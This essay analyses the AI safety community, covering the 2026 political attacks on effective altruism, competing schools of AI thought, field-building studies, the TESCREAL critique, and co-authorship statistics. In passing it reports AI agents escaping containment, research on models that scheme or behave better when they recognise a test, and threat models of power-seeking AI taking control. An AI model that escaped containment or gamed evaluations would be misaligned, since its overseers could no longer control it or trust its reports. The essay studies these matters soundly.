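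US officials responded by attacking effective altruism. An account belonging to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." Forlini quotes Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, criticizing the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, an under-secretary, calling its ideology "dangerous". Trump said fear of AI taking over the world was a hoax. Sacks described a "Doomer Industrial Complex". eNCA mentions a White House memo that accused effective altruists of caring more about shrimp than families.

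Effective altruism was a convenient target. About 70 per cent of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, and some do study shrimp welfare. An official who attacks the movement can appeal to conservatives without explaining why Coxon was wrong. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR, the non-profit that tests leading models, in a similar way, pointing out that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half of its money from the US government. None of this affects whether METR's tests are sound, though it is relevant to who should appoint safety evaluators if the law forces companies to admit them.

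### Who spread the attacks

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out whether the online criticism was spontaneous. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine had existed for some time, and all rose sharply right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, political groups that AI investors fund, or people connected with them.

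Johnston's article appeared in Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for stricter treatment of AI companies, so he has a side in the argument. That is no reason to doubt his counts, but the way he chose the sample limits what can be concluded from them. He looked for accounts that were spreading the attacks and then examined who ran them. This can establish that people with ties to the industry were prominent among the critics, but not what share of all criticism came from them, because he didn't draw a random sample of everyone who criticised AI safety that month. The timing is also weak evidence of coordination, since a burst of posts after a famous resignation could come from a secret plan or from hundreds of people reacting to the same news. Instructions, payments, or identical wording from accounts that claim to be independent would be better evidence.

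He also reports evidence against explaining the posts by industry influence alone. Some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to the industry, including the technology commentator Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few were on the left and dismissed fears about safety as industry hype. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread warnings about AI, and that they deserve scrutiny too.

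Critics on the left attacked effective altruism, although they had no obvious reason to help AI investors. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, accused the movement of giving Silicon Valley's rich a moral excuse for hoarding wealth. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complained that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Torres had called the movement a cult long before the White House took an interest in it.

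In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found more than 80 people who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI, mostly without saying so. It traced them through links from Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays social media personalities for each click or sign-up they bring in. Outsiders can identify the firm's links because they pass through a tracking address before reaching the article. There were at least two dozen such campaigns over more than a year. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China, and only three of the promoted articles favoured caution about AI.

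This is much stronger evidence of organised promotion than a rise in the number of posts, though it identifies the firm that ran the campaigns more clearly than the clients who paid for them. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, but in most cases the client has to be inferred. The evidence also does not show that anyone paid for the September attacks on effective altruism in particular.

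### Whether the attacks changed opinion

Johnston wrote that the campaign was working "in many ways", citing politicians and the White House repeating its arguments. That is a sign of success among officials, though some of them already held these views. But in a Politico poll from mid-September, 63 per cent of Americans thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, add that 17 per cent of both Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters thought this almost certain to happen. In another poll, 60 per cent of the electorate believed that AI executives who warned of danger were telling the truth.

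Forlini concludes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. The figures fit that conclusion but can't show what the campaign did, because Politico published its poll within days of the first official attacks. Coxon's resignation set off much worried news coverage as well as the attacks, so the attacks may have reduced concern slightly while the coverage raised it a lot. Separating these effects would require a before-and-after comparison, as any claim of persuasion does, with questions about effective altruism as well as AI.

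The attacks didn't end concern about AI, even inside the government, where an official could apparently dislike effective altruism and still act on some of its worries. In October a new official group, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on the risk of losing control of models. It asked Emil Michael, the under-secretary who had called effective altruism dangerous, to set up a system for reporting AI incidents.

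The campaign may have had more effect on what people call themselves. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP, in a report that eNCA republished, that the movement was "on an up", citing attendance at its New York conference, though he has an interest in saying so. Olvera (2026), a long-standing member, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that AI safety is becoming a separate movement, with its own courses and fellowships, and that many people who work on it would rather not call themselves effective altruists. She describes those who put the chance of human extinction above 50 per cent as a loud minority. Her evidence comes mostly from people she knows, and the separation she describes began well before September.

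### The normal-technology view finds readers

Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, came from the academic circle that had started the fairness workshops. He wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning with Barocas and Hardt, and gave a popular talk at the first FAccT on 21 competing definitions of fairness. He and Kapoor then became known for exposing AI products that did not work and debunking exaggerated claims, in a newsletter and a 2024 book, both called *AI Snake Oil*. They already had thousands of readers when they published the essay in April 2025.

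The essay gave those readers a positive theory alongside the criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from the power people give it. A capable model becomes dangerous mainly when somebody connects it to bank accounts, factories or weapons, and institutions can refuse to do so. Developers can't make a model safe by training alone, because harm often depends on context the model lacks. A model that writes a persuasive business email has no information about whether the sender intends to defraud someone, so the defence has to come from email filters and trained staff. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, as some safety researchers want, since that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies never making a mistake.

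Sam Altman soon provided evidence of slow adoption. He wrote in August 2025 that, before GPT-5, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users were using its stronger "reasoning" models on a given day, almost a year after OpenAI had introduced them.

Narayanan and Kapoor made an important concession in November 2025, when they and members of the *AI 2027* team published a list of shared views in the magazine Asterisk. Both sides accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of human-level AI. They also accepted that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread within the next few years. This turned much of their disagreement about what AI is into a disagreement about timing. It also made the normal-technology view easier to test, because Narayanan and Kapoor had named a development that would count against it.

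The rapid progress in mathematics in 2026 is compatible with the normal-technology view, since the essay allowed for fast progress in what models can do. Automated research is a more serious challenge. Hashim and colleagues reported in September that, according to Anthropic, AI "leads" more than a quarter of the company's research and development. If AI comes to do most of the work of improving AI, one of the essay's three speed limits, the time it takes to invent new methods, will largely disappear. The other two, the time it takes to build products and to get people to adopt them, could still hold, and an AI company's experience is a poor guide to how quickly hospitals or law firms will change.

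The claim that keeping control would not be especially hard has lost the most credibility. By September 2026, AI agents had broken out of containment, which Aaronson counted as one of the sceptics' own warning signs. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an escape shows that a company neglected ordinary computer security, which their essay asks companies to improve. That reply is reasonable for a single failure, but it would become unconvincing if agents kept escaping from companies that had adopted the recommended precautions.

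In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms children. They based their case on an earlier consumer-protection suit against Meta. The essay favours this kind of government response, which relies on ordinary law, though nobody thought this harm would need a new theory of AI.

### Universities, companies and the state

AI ethics recruits mainly through academic posts. A professor who publishes at FAccT trains students, who review papers for the conference and may become professors themselves. Most of the chairs FAccT lists for 2026 work at universities, with a few at companies and advocacy groups. Companies have also employed many of the school's researchers, but Google showed in 2020 that these jobs give critics little protection. FAccT received a record number of submissions after turning down money from Google and Meta, so the school's growth does not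 seem to have depended on those two sponsors. But FAccT replaced part of that money with funding from other companies, so nobody knows how it would do without any corporate money.

The normal-technology view is also based in universities, but it has hardly any system for recruiting people. Many of its readers had already thought along the same lines, and the view comes with no fellowships, conference or career. Readers can adopt it without giving anything up and drop it just as easily. Its argument may discourage supporters from building a recruitment system, because people who expect ordinary institutions to manage AI have less reason to found special ones.

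Accelerationists recruit through companies, where investors can give a founder money and publicity, and they later moved into government. The safety school also gained much of its influence through companies, such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but its donors funded research and training as well.

AI ethics also had a place in government under Biden. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped build up FAccT, worked in the White House science office and helped write the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint had no legal force, and the next administration disregarded it. Sacks and Krishnan got their influence from an election and could lose it in another. But the professors whom universities hired to study fairness are still training students, even though the government has cut their grants.

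## Studies of the AI safety community from inside and outside

Donors to the safety school funded training and research as well as companies, and a community grew up around that work with its own books, websites and contests. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang studied how this community passes on its ideas. An epistemic culture is a group's way of deciding what it knows, including what its members read, whom they trust and what they accept as a good argument.

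Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student at an American university. The student joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discovers the online forums, decides on a career reducing risks from AI and takes a job building language models. The student notices only then how far the same community's ideas have spread through industry, universities, the press and government. The researchers think many people have taken a similar path.

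### Starting from the FTX grants

Ahmed's team began its research in 2022 with a list of grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency company. The fund was spending heavily on AI safety, and Ahmed explains in Overthink's *Episode 101* that the team used it to find out who did such work. Most of the people they noticed had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy or physics. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some recipients were computer science professors who used the money to buy a semester off teaching. They thought of it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the donor's ideas.

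Because the study starts from a list of an effective altruist donor's grants, it will include many people with ties to effective altruism and miss people such as an engineer who worries about AI but never applied for a grant. It is therefore a better guide to the part of the field that the movement funded than to everyone who fears advanced AI.

The Future Fund closed in November 2022, when FTX went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI. Ahmed recalls asking the team why their work would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023, but the community grew instead. This was an imperfect natural test of whether the school depended on its money, because Open Philanthropy was still making grants and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. The community could evidently survive the loss of one large donor, but it has not had to operate without large donors altogether.

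Ahmed is not a neutral observer. She had worked at the AI Now Institute, which criticizes the technology industry, and she told Overthink that many researchers regard AI safety work as pseudoscientific and fear-mongering. An unsympathetic outsider can notice habits that members of the community take for granted, and members can check whether her description is accurate, but her opinion of their ideas needs separate support.

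### Forums and career advice

Ahmed and colleagues examined four places where the community produces knowledge and brings people in: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

Newcomers usually start by reading. Besides *Superintelligence*, Ahmed's list of the community's standard books includes MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Many students read them in a group. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post from inside the community, warns that people in these groups may skim the readings and accept the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some may do so even when they notice that they are confused. The post gives no figures for how often this happens, but it describes people being persuaded more by trust in the group than by the arguments.

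A newcomer's next step is to write on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, where anyone can comment and readers vote each post and comment up or down. The votes give an author a score, called karma, and the votes of people with a lot of karma count for more. Newcomers can therefore earn a reputation without a degree or a job in the field. But that reputation comes mostly from people who already have one, so the system may reward agreement as well as good reasoning.

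The AI Alignment Forum is harder to get into. Transformer reports that the forum's moderators do not consider professional alignment work enough. An author has to win "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by first posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, publishes guides, runs a job board and advises people individually for free. A student who asks how to do the most good learns which problems the organisation ranks highest, which jobs address them and whom to talk to. In 2025 the organisation made AI its main focus, so a student with no particular cause in mind now hears mostly about AI.

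Some newcomers become recruiters themselves. *Now what?*, another insider's post, describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that a person who recruits two others like themselves has doubled their impact. The post points out that if everyone followed this advice, nobody would be left to do the research.

People can also belong to a community without accepting all its beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had met people in effective altruist clothing who said they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Friendship may keep such people around long enough to be persuaded, or they may stay for their friends without being persuaded.

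### Forecasting

Members of the community tend to state their beliefs about AI as probabilities, and newcomers learn to do the same. They might give a date by which they think human-level AI is as likely as not, or a "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. They can practise on forecasting sites such as Metaculus, using questions that will soon have answers. Things that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. A good record earns respect and is harder to fake than a confident manner. But success at predicting next year's events is only indirect evidence that someone can predict human extinction.

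Larger forecasts break a question into steps. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He put the chance that people would be able to build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65 per cent. Each later figure assumed that the earlier steps had happened:

- People have strong incentives to build such systems: 80 per cent.
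- Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive: 40 per cent.
- Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage: 65 per cent.
- The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control: 40 per cent.
- That loss of control is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

Multiplying all six figures gives about 5 per cent. Someone who thinks the 40 per cent for the difficulty of building safe systems should be 10 per cent gets about 1.3 per cent instead. This makes it easy to find exactly where two people disagree. But a newcomer who learns to argue this way also learns which questions to argue about, and a critic who worries mainly about corporate power has no figure to change because none of the six covers it.

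The habit has reached politicians. Hendrix says that Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, went round the room at one of his AI forums for experts and asked people for their p(doom). Haas's theory of expert influence would predict this. Ahmed adds that the community has set up its own polling organisations, whose statistics about public fear of AI reach journalists and policymakers. She acknowledges that older institutions have always used polls this way.

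### Research papers and prizes

Safety researchers often post their work on forums before, or instead of, sending it to a journal. Other people comment quickly and build on it. A newcomer can join in by explaining someone's result more clearly, finding a mistake or running the next experiment, and established researchers may notice.

It is less clear how to tell whether this work is succeeding. Ahmed's team also interviewed people who work on alignment about what they did every day and how they knew they were getting closer to their goal. Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP), where the team worked, described this as research on "emergent work practices". Neural network researchers could eventually point to their ImageNet scores, but a field without such a test has to rely more on approval from respected colleagues to judge whether its work is succeeding.

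Prize competitions attract people who have no such colleagues yet. Entrants have to learn the problem as the organisers describe it, and a good entry brings them money and the judges' attention. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a contest on how to get an AI system to report what it knows, even when its human evaluators would prefer a different answer. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but nobody won the larger prizes for a full solution. Another contest that year, an attempt at what Frickel and Gross call framing, offered $20,000 for short arguments that would persuade researchers, executives or policymakers to take AI risk seriously.

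Contests can also attract dissenting arguments. The Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of AI risk in either direction, but it collapsed before awarding the prize. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and gave one of its two top prizes to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect AI to transform the economy, or to destroy humanity, within the next 30 years.

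### How much each practice adds

Ahmed and colleagues make a good case that these practices reinforce one another. A forum post can lead to a prize, a prize to an introduction and an introduction to a job, and at each stage the newcomer has more friends who share the same concerns. But this kind of description can't show how much each practice matters. Suppose that 100 students join a reading group and ten of them later work in AI safety. If eight would have done so anyway, the group added only two, and talking to all ten would not reveal which two they were.

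The study also offers little evidence on whether the safety school is unusual, because it excludes the other communities by design. AI ethics has standard readings too, including "Gender Shades" and "Stochastic Parrots", as well as its own conference, foundation grants and professors who recruit students. Public forecasts and weighted votes may be more distinctive of the safety school, but only a study of both communities could establish that.

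Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruism's work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They found that claims to technical expertise were central to how the movement justifies its giving, and that people in the movement disagree about how far it should direct the production of knowledge. Donors also measure and rank problems when choosing between health charities, so the habit did not come from a belief in superintelligence.

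Members of the AI safety community share habits and seem to learn to ask the same questions, but they often disagree on the answers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 interviews with experts in the field, too few to show how common each opinion is. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected. *aog's Shortform* sketches two large clusters. People around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, LessWrong and Pause AI think catastrophe is likely and want to pause or stop development, while people around Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic work with AI companies on practical safety techniques. Most people inside each cluster still disagree with each other on many important questions.

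### The TESCREAL thesis

"The TESCREAL bundle," by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, appeared in the same special issue of First Monday but used a different method, intellectual genealogy, which traces where a group's ideas came from. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence to transform the world fairly soon, and cosmists, like extropians, want intelligent life to spread through space in forms very different from people today. Torres belonged to this community for ten years and worked on AI safety.

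Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains why Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested in AI companies, but not why people founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In Torres's account, the founders were heavily influenced by movements that expected superintelligence to bring either utopia or extinction. In its summary of the argument, DAIR, Gebru's institute, traces the values behind the pursuit of human-level AI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve the human population by influencing who had children. DAIR says racist and ableist attitudes from that tradition are still widespread in the movement to build such AI. It also says the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps their builders avoid responsibility.

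Torres's account of the companies' origins is well supported. DeepMind's founders met their first big investor through the Singularity Summit. But Torres also thinks that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about human-level AI today. That is doubtful, because Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

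The link to eugenics is harder to assess. Ahmed points out that *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for particular traits, so critics did not invent the interest in genetic improvement. But an idea's origins don't determine what its later users believe. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", and his follower Karl Pearson also developed much of the statistics of correlation, which AI ethics researchers now use to detect discrimination. Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that a set of values is more likely than a mathematical technique to retain its founders' prejudices. To establish that, they would have to show that today's members hold those values, which tracing the history of the ideas can't do.

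*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's reply in the magazine Asterisk, distinguishes a person's beliefs from the premises of the conversations they join. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI development and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will be among the most important technologies in history and that human minds are not unique. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and in the right to criticise rulers, and "liberal democracy" would be a useful name for what they share, but it would not help the peasant predict how either party would vote on taxes. In the same way, an outsider can use the term TESCREAL to follow a debate in Silicon Valley, but not to work out what a particular effective altruist thinks. Many effective altruists accept that AI is dangerous without wanting to become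 posthuman.

Brennan also thinks much of the quarrel is about facts. Ord put the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who believed that, and thought AI was no more dangerous, would want to do more about the climate than most people do. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is the bigger threat, and Torres would have to dispute that estimate directly.

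Some of Brennan's reply is weaker. Brennan cites passages in which Torres called for an end to innovation and economic growth, and concludes that Torres's criticism comes from a complete rejection of technological progress. If that reading is accurate, it is a good objection to Torres's politics, but it has no bearing on where the AI companies' founders got their ideas. Brennan also explains away Torres's argument by its source, which is what Brennan accuses Torres of doing to others.

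Torres's more careful point is that some writers on existential risk count our posthuman descendants as part of humanity, so by their definition our species could disappear without human extinction having happened. This doesn't mean that everyone who warns of extinction wants to replace people. An AI that killed everyone and made paperclips would be a disaster whether or not humanity is defined to include posthumans.

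Torres accepts that many employees of the AI companies reject these ideas or have never noticed their own connection to them. So the founders' history can't reveal the motives of current employees, let alone those of investors or of scientists such as Hinton. A better test of the bundle would be to ask a large sample of people in the field about each of the seven views separately and see how often people hold them together.

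### A field where people know each other

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the publication's account of the community's insularity is unlikely to be hostile. However, the funding might also make Transformer less critical of Coefficient Giving.

Much of the field lives in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer reports that some researchers live with, date and talk online to almost no one outside the community. People rely on these connections when they hire. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, said that he has to vet strangers, but that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows. Hiring this way is sensible for one busy person, but if most teams do it, a capable outsider may never get a first job, and the field becomes more uniform without anyone intending it.

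The same few people can be funders, researchers, regulators and friends. The evaluator METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. He later led safety at the US government's AI standards centre, and he is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. A tester who reaches an unwelcome result might therefore let down a former colleague, a funder and a friend at once, though these ties don't show that any test of a model was biased.

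Disclosure would help outsiders judge such cases. When Ahmed first presented the study, Molly Crockett, an academic in the audience, asked whether the field had disclosure rules like those for tobacco-funded research. Ahmed said she and her colleagues had instead seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's connection to effective altruism. AI ethics had a similar gap in its disclosure rules when FAccT accepted the Pymetrics audit.

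David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at the usual machine-learning conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. The first reason is worrying, because the people most likely to find a mistake are often those the author had not thought of talking to.

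Some researchers think this has already affected the science. One group compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with research on ape language about 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped apes could use language read too much into the apes' behavior. The group noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers on scheming, and warned of groupthink. The group wanted better evidence because it took the risk of scheming seriously.

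The rise of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers, is harder to explain. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. But *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that scientific attention to interpretability was about 37 times what its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, so grants alone seem a poor explanation. Anthropic's influence could still explain the rise, because a company can pay its own researchers or make a subject fashionable without grants. In a discussion under *The AI people have been right a lot*, members of the movement disagreed about whether the safety community had sped up the field's growth at all, since AI companies have commercial reasons to understand their models.

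Companies also decide which of their research outsiders get to read. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. Another former researcher there said it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides. If that is typical, these companies' publications make AI look safer than their own researchers think it is, whereas people who dismiss safety research as hype would expect the opposite.

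### The defence of working outside universities

Safety researchers have good reasons for much of this. Most academics ignored AI safety for years, so the few people who cared about it had to find money and colleagues among themselves. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in machine learning is also often poor, and one leading conference has had to warn its reviewers against using ChatGPT to do their reviews. Researchers throughout the field now post papers online before peer review. Scientists in other fields also marry one another, and universities try to find jobs for these couples.

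Critics of the safety school have been in the same position. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue that included the studies by Ahmed's team and by Gebru and Torres, told Hendrix that its papers had been hard to publish. Earlier reviewers had discouraged some authors from writing about power or being so negative about the computing community, so the contributors reviewed one another's work instead. People with unpopular ideas often have to do something similar, and in both communities it means that the reviewers probably sympathise with the author.

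The need for speed justifies posting results early, but researchers can still send the same work to outside reviewers afterwards. The defence that outsiders neglect the field is also weaker than it was. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the old suspicion of the field to wariness of someone recruiting for a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Many outsiders who once had no interest in safety research would now be willing to check it.

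### A proposed code for safety research

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes rules for such checking. He argues that safety claims need unusually strong evidence because they are claims that something will *not* happen. Ordinary testing is poorly suited to showing this. Even if a model passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, the usual statistical upper limit on its failure rate is still about 0.3 per cent. If the model can recognise a test and behave better during it, even that limit is too low.

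Navaie's code has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. It also has several levels of disclosure, which let researchers have their claims checked without publishing dangerous details or a company's secrets. A paper that followed the code would be easier to check, but Navaie does not suggest that the code could certify an AI system as safe.

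In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or the remaining risk substantively, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. With a sample of ten, the share of papers across the field that cite such a check could still be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie also did all the coding himself, but a larger study with a second coder is under way.

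The zero is also weaker evidence against the field than it seems. A paper that reports a new result can rarely cite a replication of it, because nobody else has had the chance to try. Checking each paper two years later, and doing the same for ten ordinary machine-learning papers, would be more informative. Without that comparison, the pilot can't show whether safety researchers check one another's work less than other machine-learning researchers do.

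A researcher who adopted the code alone would publish more slowly than rivals, so Navaie looks to conferences, funders and laboratories to introduce it together. The concentration of funding that critics complain about could help. If Coefficient Giving required outside verification for its grants, and paid for it, much of the field would have to adopt the practice quickly.

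## What publication and co-authorship records show

Databases of published papers cover thousands of researchers, so they offer a broader test of the complaint that AI safety researchers work mostly with one another. They record who wrote with whom, on what subject and sometimes who funded the work. They contain much less about what researchers believe or how they came to believe it.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used such records to measure the distance between the safety and ethics schools. They began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences, including general machine-learning meetings such as NeurIPS, several on language processing, and the two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. They searched these papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which reduced the total to 11,831.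 Many of the remaining papers had little to do with either subject, so they used a language model to select those mainly about safety or ethics, based on titles and abstracts. This left 6,442 papers. The model's decisions agreed closely with those of two people who checked a sample.

Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety terms (2,874 papers), pure ethics if it matched only ethics terms (2,959), and mixed if it matched both (609). They labelled each author in the same way, by combining the scores of everything that person had written.

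The safety terms cover much work outside the AI safety school. Terms about catastrophe and extinction make up one of eight groups, and the others include "jailbreaking", "interpretability" and "validation". Someone who trains chatbots to refuse harmful requests could count as a pure safety author without worrying about extinction. The study therefore measures the distance between two vocabularies, which is only a rough guide to the distance between the two schools.

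### The 83 per cent figure

Homophily is the share of co-authorship links that stay within one group. Roytburg and Miller calculated a homophily of 83.1 per cent for the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection. Whether that is high depends on what the share would be if people chose their co-authors without regard to school.

The collection has 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. If we pick two of these 2,236 people at random, the chance that both are in safety is (1,233 ÷ 2,236)², or about 30.4 per cent, and the chance that both are in ethics is (1,003 ÷ 2,236)², or about 20.1 per cent. Random mixing would therefore put about 50.5 per cent of links within one group. The 83 per cent figure is well above that, but random mixing would produce much of it.

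This calculation leaves out the other 2,328 authors, 51 per cent of the total, who are mixed. If they were treated as a third group, random mixing would give a homophily of 12 per cent if only safety–safety and ethics–ethics links counted as staying within a group, or 38 per cent if links between two mixed authors counted as well.

Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated mixed authors, but their other results provide enough information to work it out. They report that 73.5 per cent of links involving a safety author went to another safety author, and 68.2 per cent of links involving an ethics author went to another ethics author. Suppose there were 100 links between the two sides. There would then be 277 links between safety authors and 214 between ethics authors. The share of links within a group would be (277 + 214) ÷ 591, or 83.1 per cent, which is exactly the published figure.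 This leaves no links to a third group, so every author must have been on one side or the other.

The links between the sides must also involve mixed authors. A paper written by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would contain safety terms, ethics terms or both, so at least one author would no longer be pure. Homophily among pure authors is therefore 100 per cent by definition. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned mixed authors to a side, presumably according to which vocabulary they used more. Their description of the 83 per cent as collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" can't be right, because many of these people have published work that uses both vocabularies.

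With the mixed authors sorted into sides, the random baseline is about 51 per cent, because the published figures imply that the two sides have similar numbers of links. That is still too low for a fair comparison, because authors are labelled by their papers, so two people who share a paper are likely to share a label too. In a simple example, everyone writes two papers and tosses a coin to choose the subject of each. Another toss decides the side of anyone who has written one of each kind. Two people who have written one paper together each have a three-in-four chance of ending up on that paper's side. They end up on the same side 62.5 per cent of the time, even though nobody chooses colleagues by school.

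Roytburg and Miller compared their result with two kinds of random network. In one they kept the links and shuffled the authors' labels, and in the other they redrew the links but kept each author's number of links. Homophily in the real network was significantly higher than in either. Neither test removes the problem, however, because both break the connection between a person's label and the papers it came from. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels from them. A real division would probably remain, since the two groups have different methods and partly different conferences, but the study can't show how large it is.

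It also lacks a comparison with other pairs of neighbouring fields. Researchers in computer vision and language processing, who aren't usually seen as rival camps, may write together just as rarely.

### A few well-connected people

To find the people who connect the two sides, Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors appeared on 88.1 per cent of these chains. Their summary gives this figure for 5 per cent of papers, but the detailed results concern authors. They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile and depends on a handful of people.

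The comparison with random labels weakens this conclusion. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the top 5 per cent of authors still appeared on 86.4 per cent of the chains. The actual division between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points to that figure. Prolific researchers with many co-authors connect almost everyone in a co-authorship network.

Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the share of chains that ran through the top 1 per cent from 58 per cent to zero. The share also fell to zero in both kinds of random network. The top 1 per cent of 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, so removing 100 should remove all of them.

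Distances between authors give better evidence of a gap between the schools. In the co-authorship network, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, against 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. The figure was 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety authors and 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics authors, so ethics researchers were less closely connected with one another than with safety researchers. These results fit a fairly close-knit safety community and an ethics community scattered across many departments better than they fit two closed camps.

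The study leaves out preprints on arXiv, where AI researchers usually post papers first, and everything on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Roytburg and Miller had sensible reasons for excluding arXiv, since its papers have not been peer reviewed and many appear again at conferences. But the study therefore misses safety researchers who rarely publish at conferences, including the kind who told David Krueger that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. These researchers are probably among the least likely to write with someone from AI ethics, so the safety school as a whole may be more separate from AI ethics than its conference papers suggest.

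Co-authorship records can't distinguish persuasion from selection either. A student may come to worry about AI because a supervisor does, or may choose that supervisor because they were already worried. Publication dates could help. If researchers usually published their first safety paper only after working with a safety author on something else, that would suggest influence. Roytburg and Miller combined all six years into one network, so their results do not show the order of events.

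### What counts as safety research

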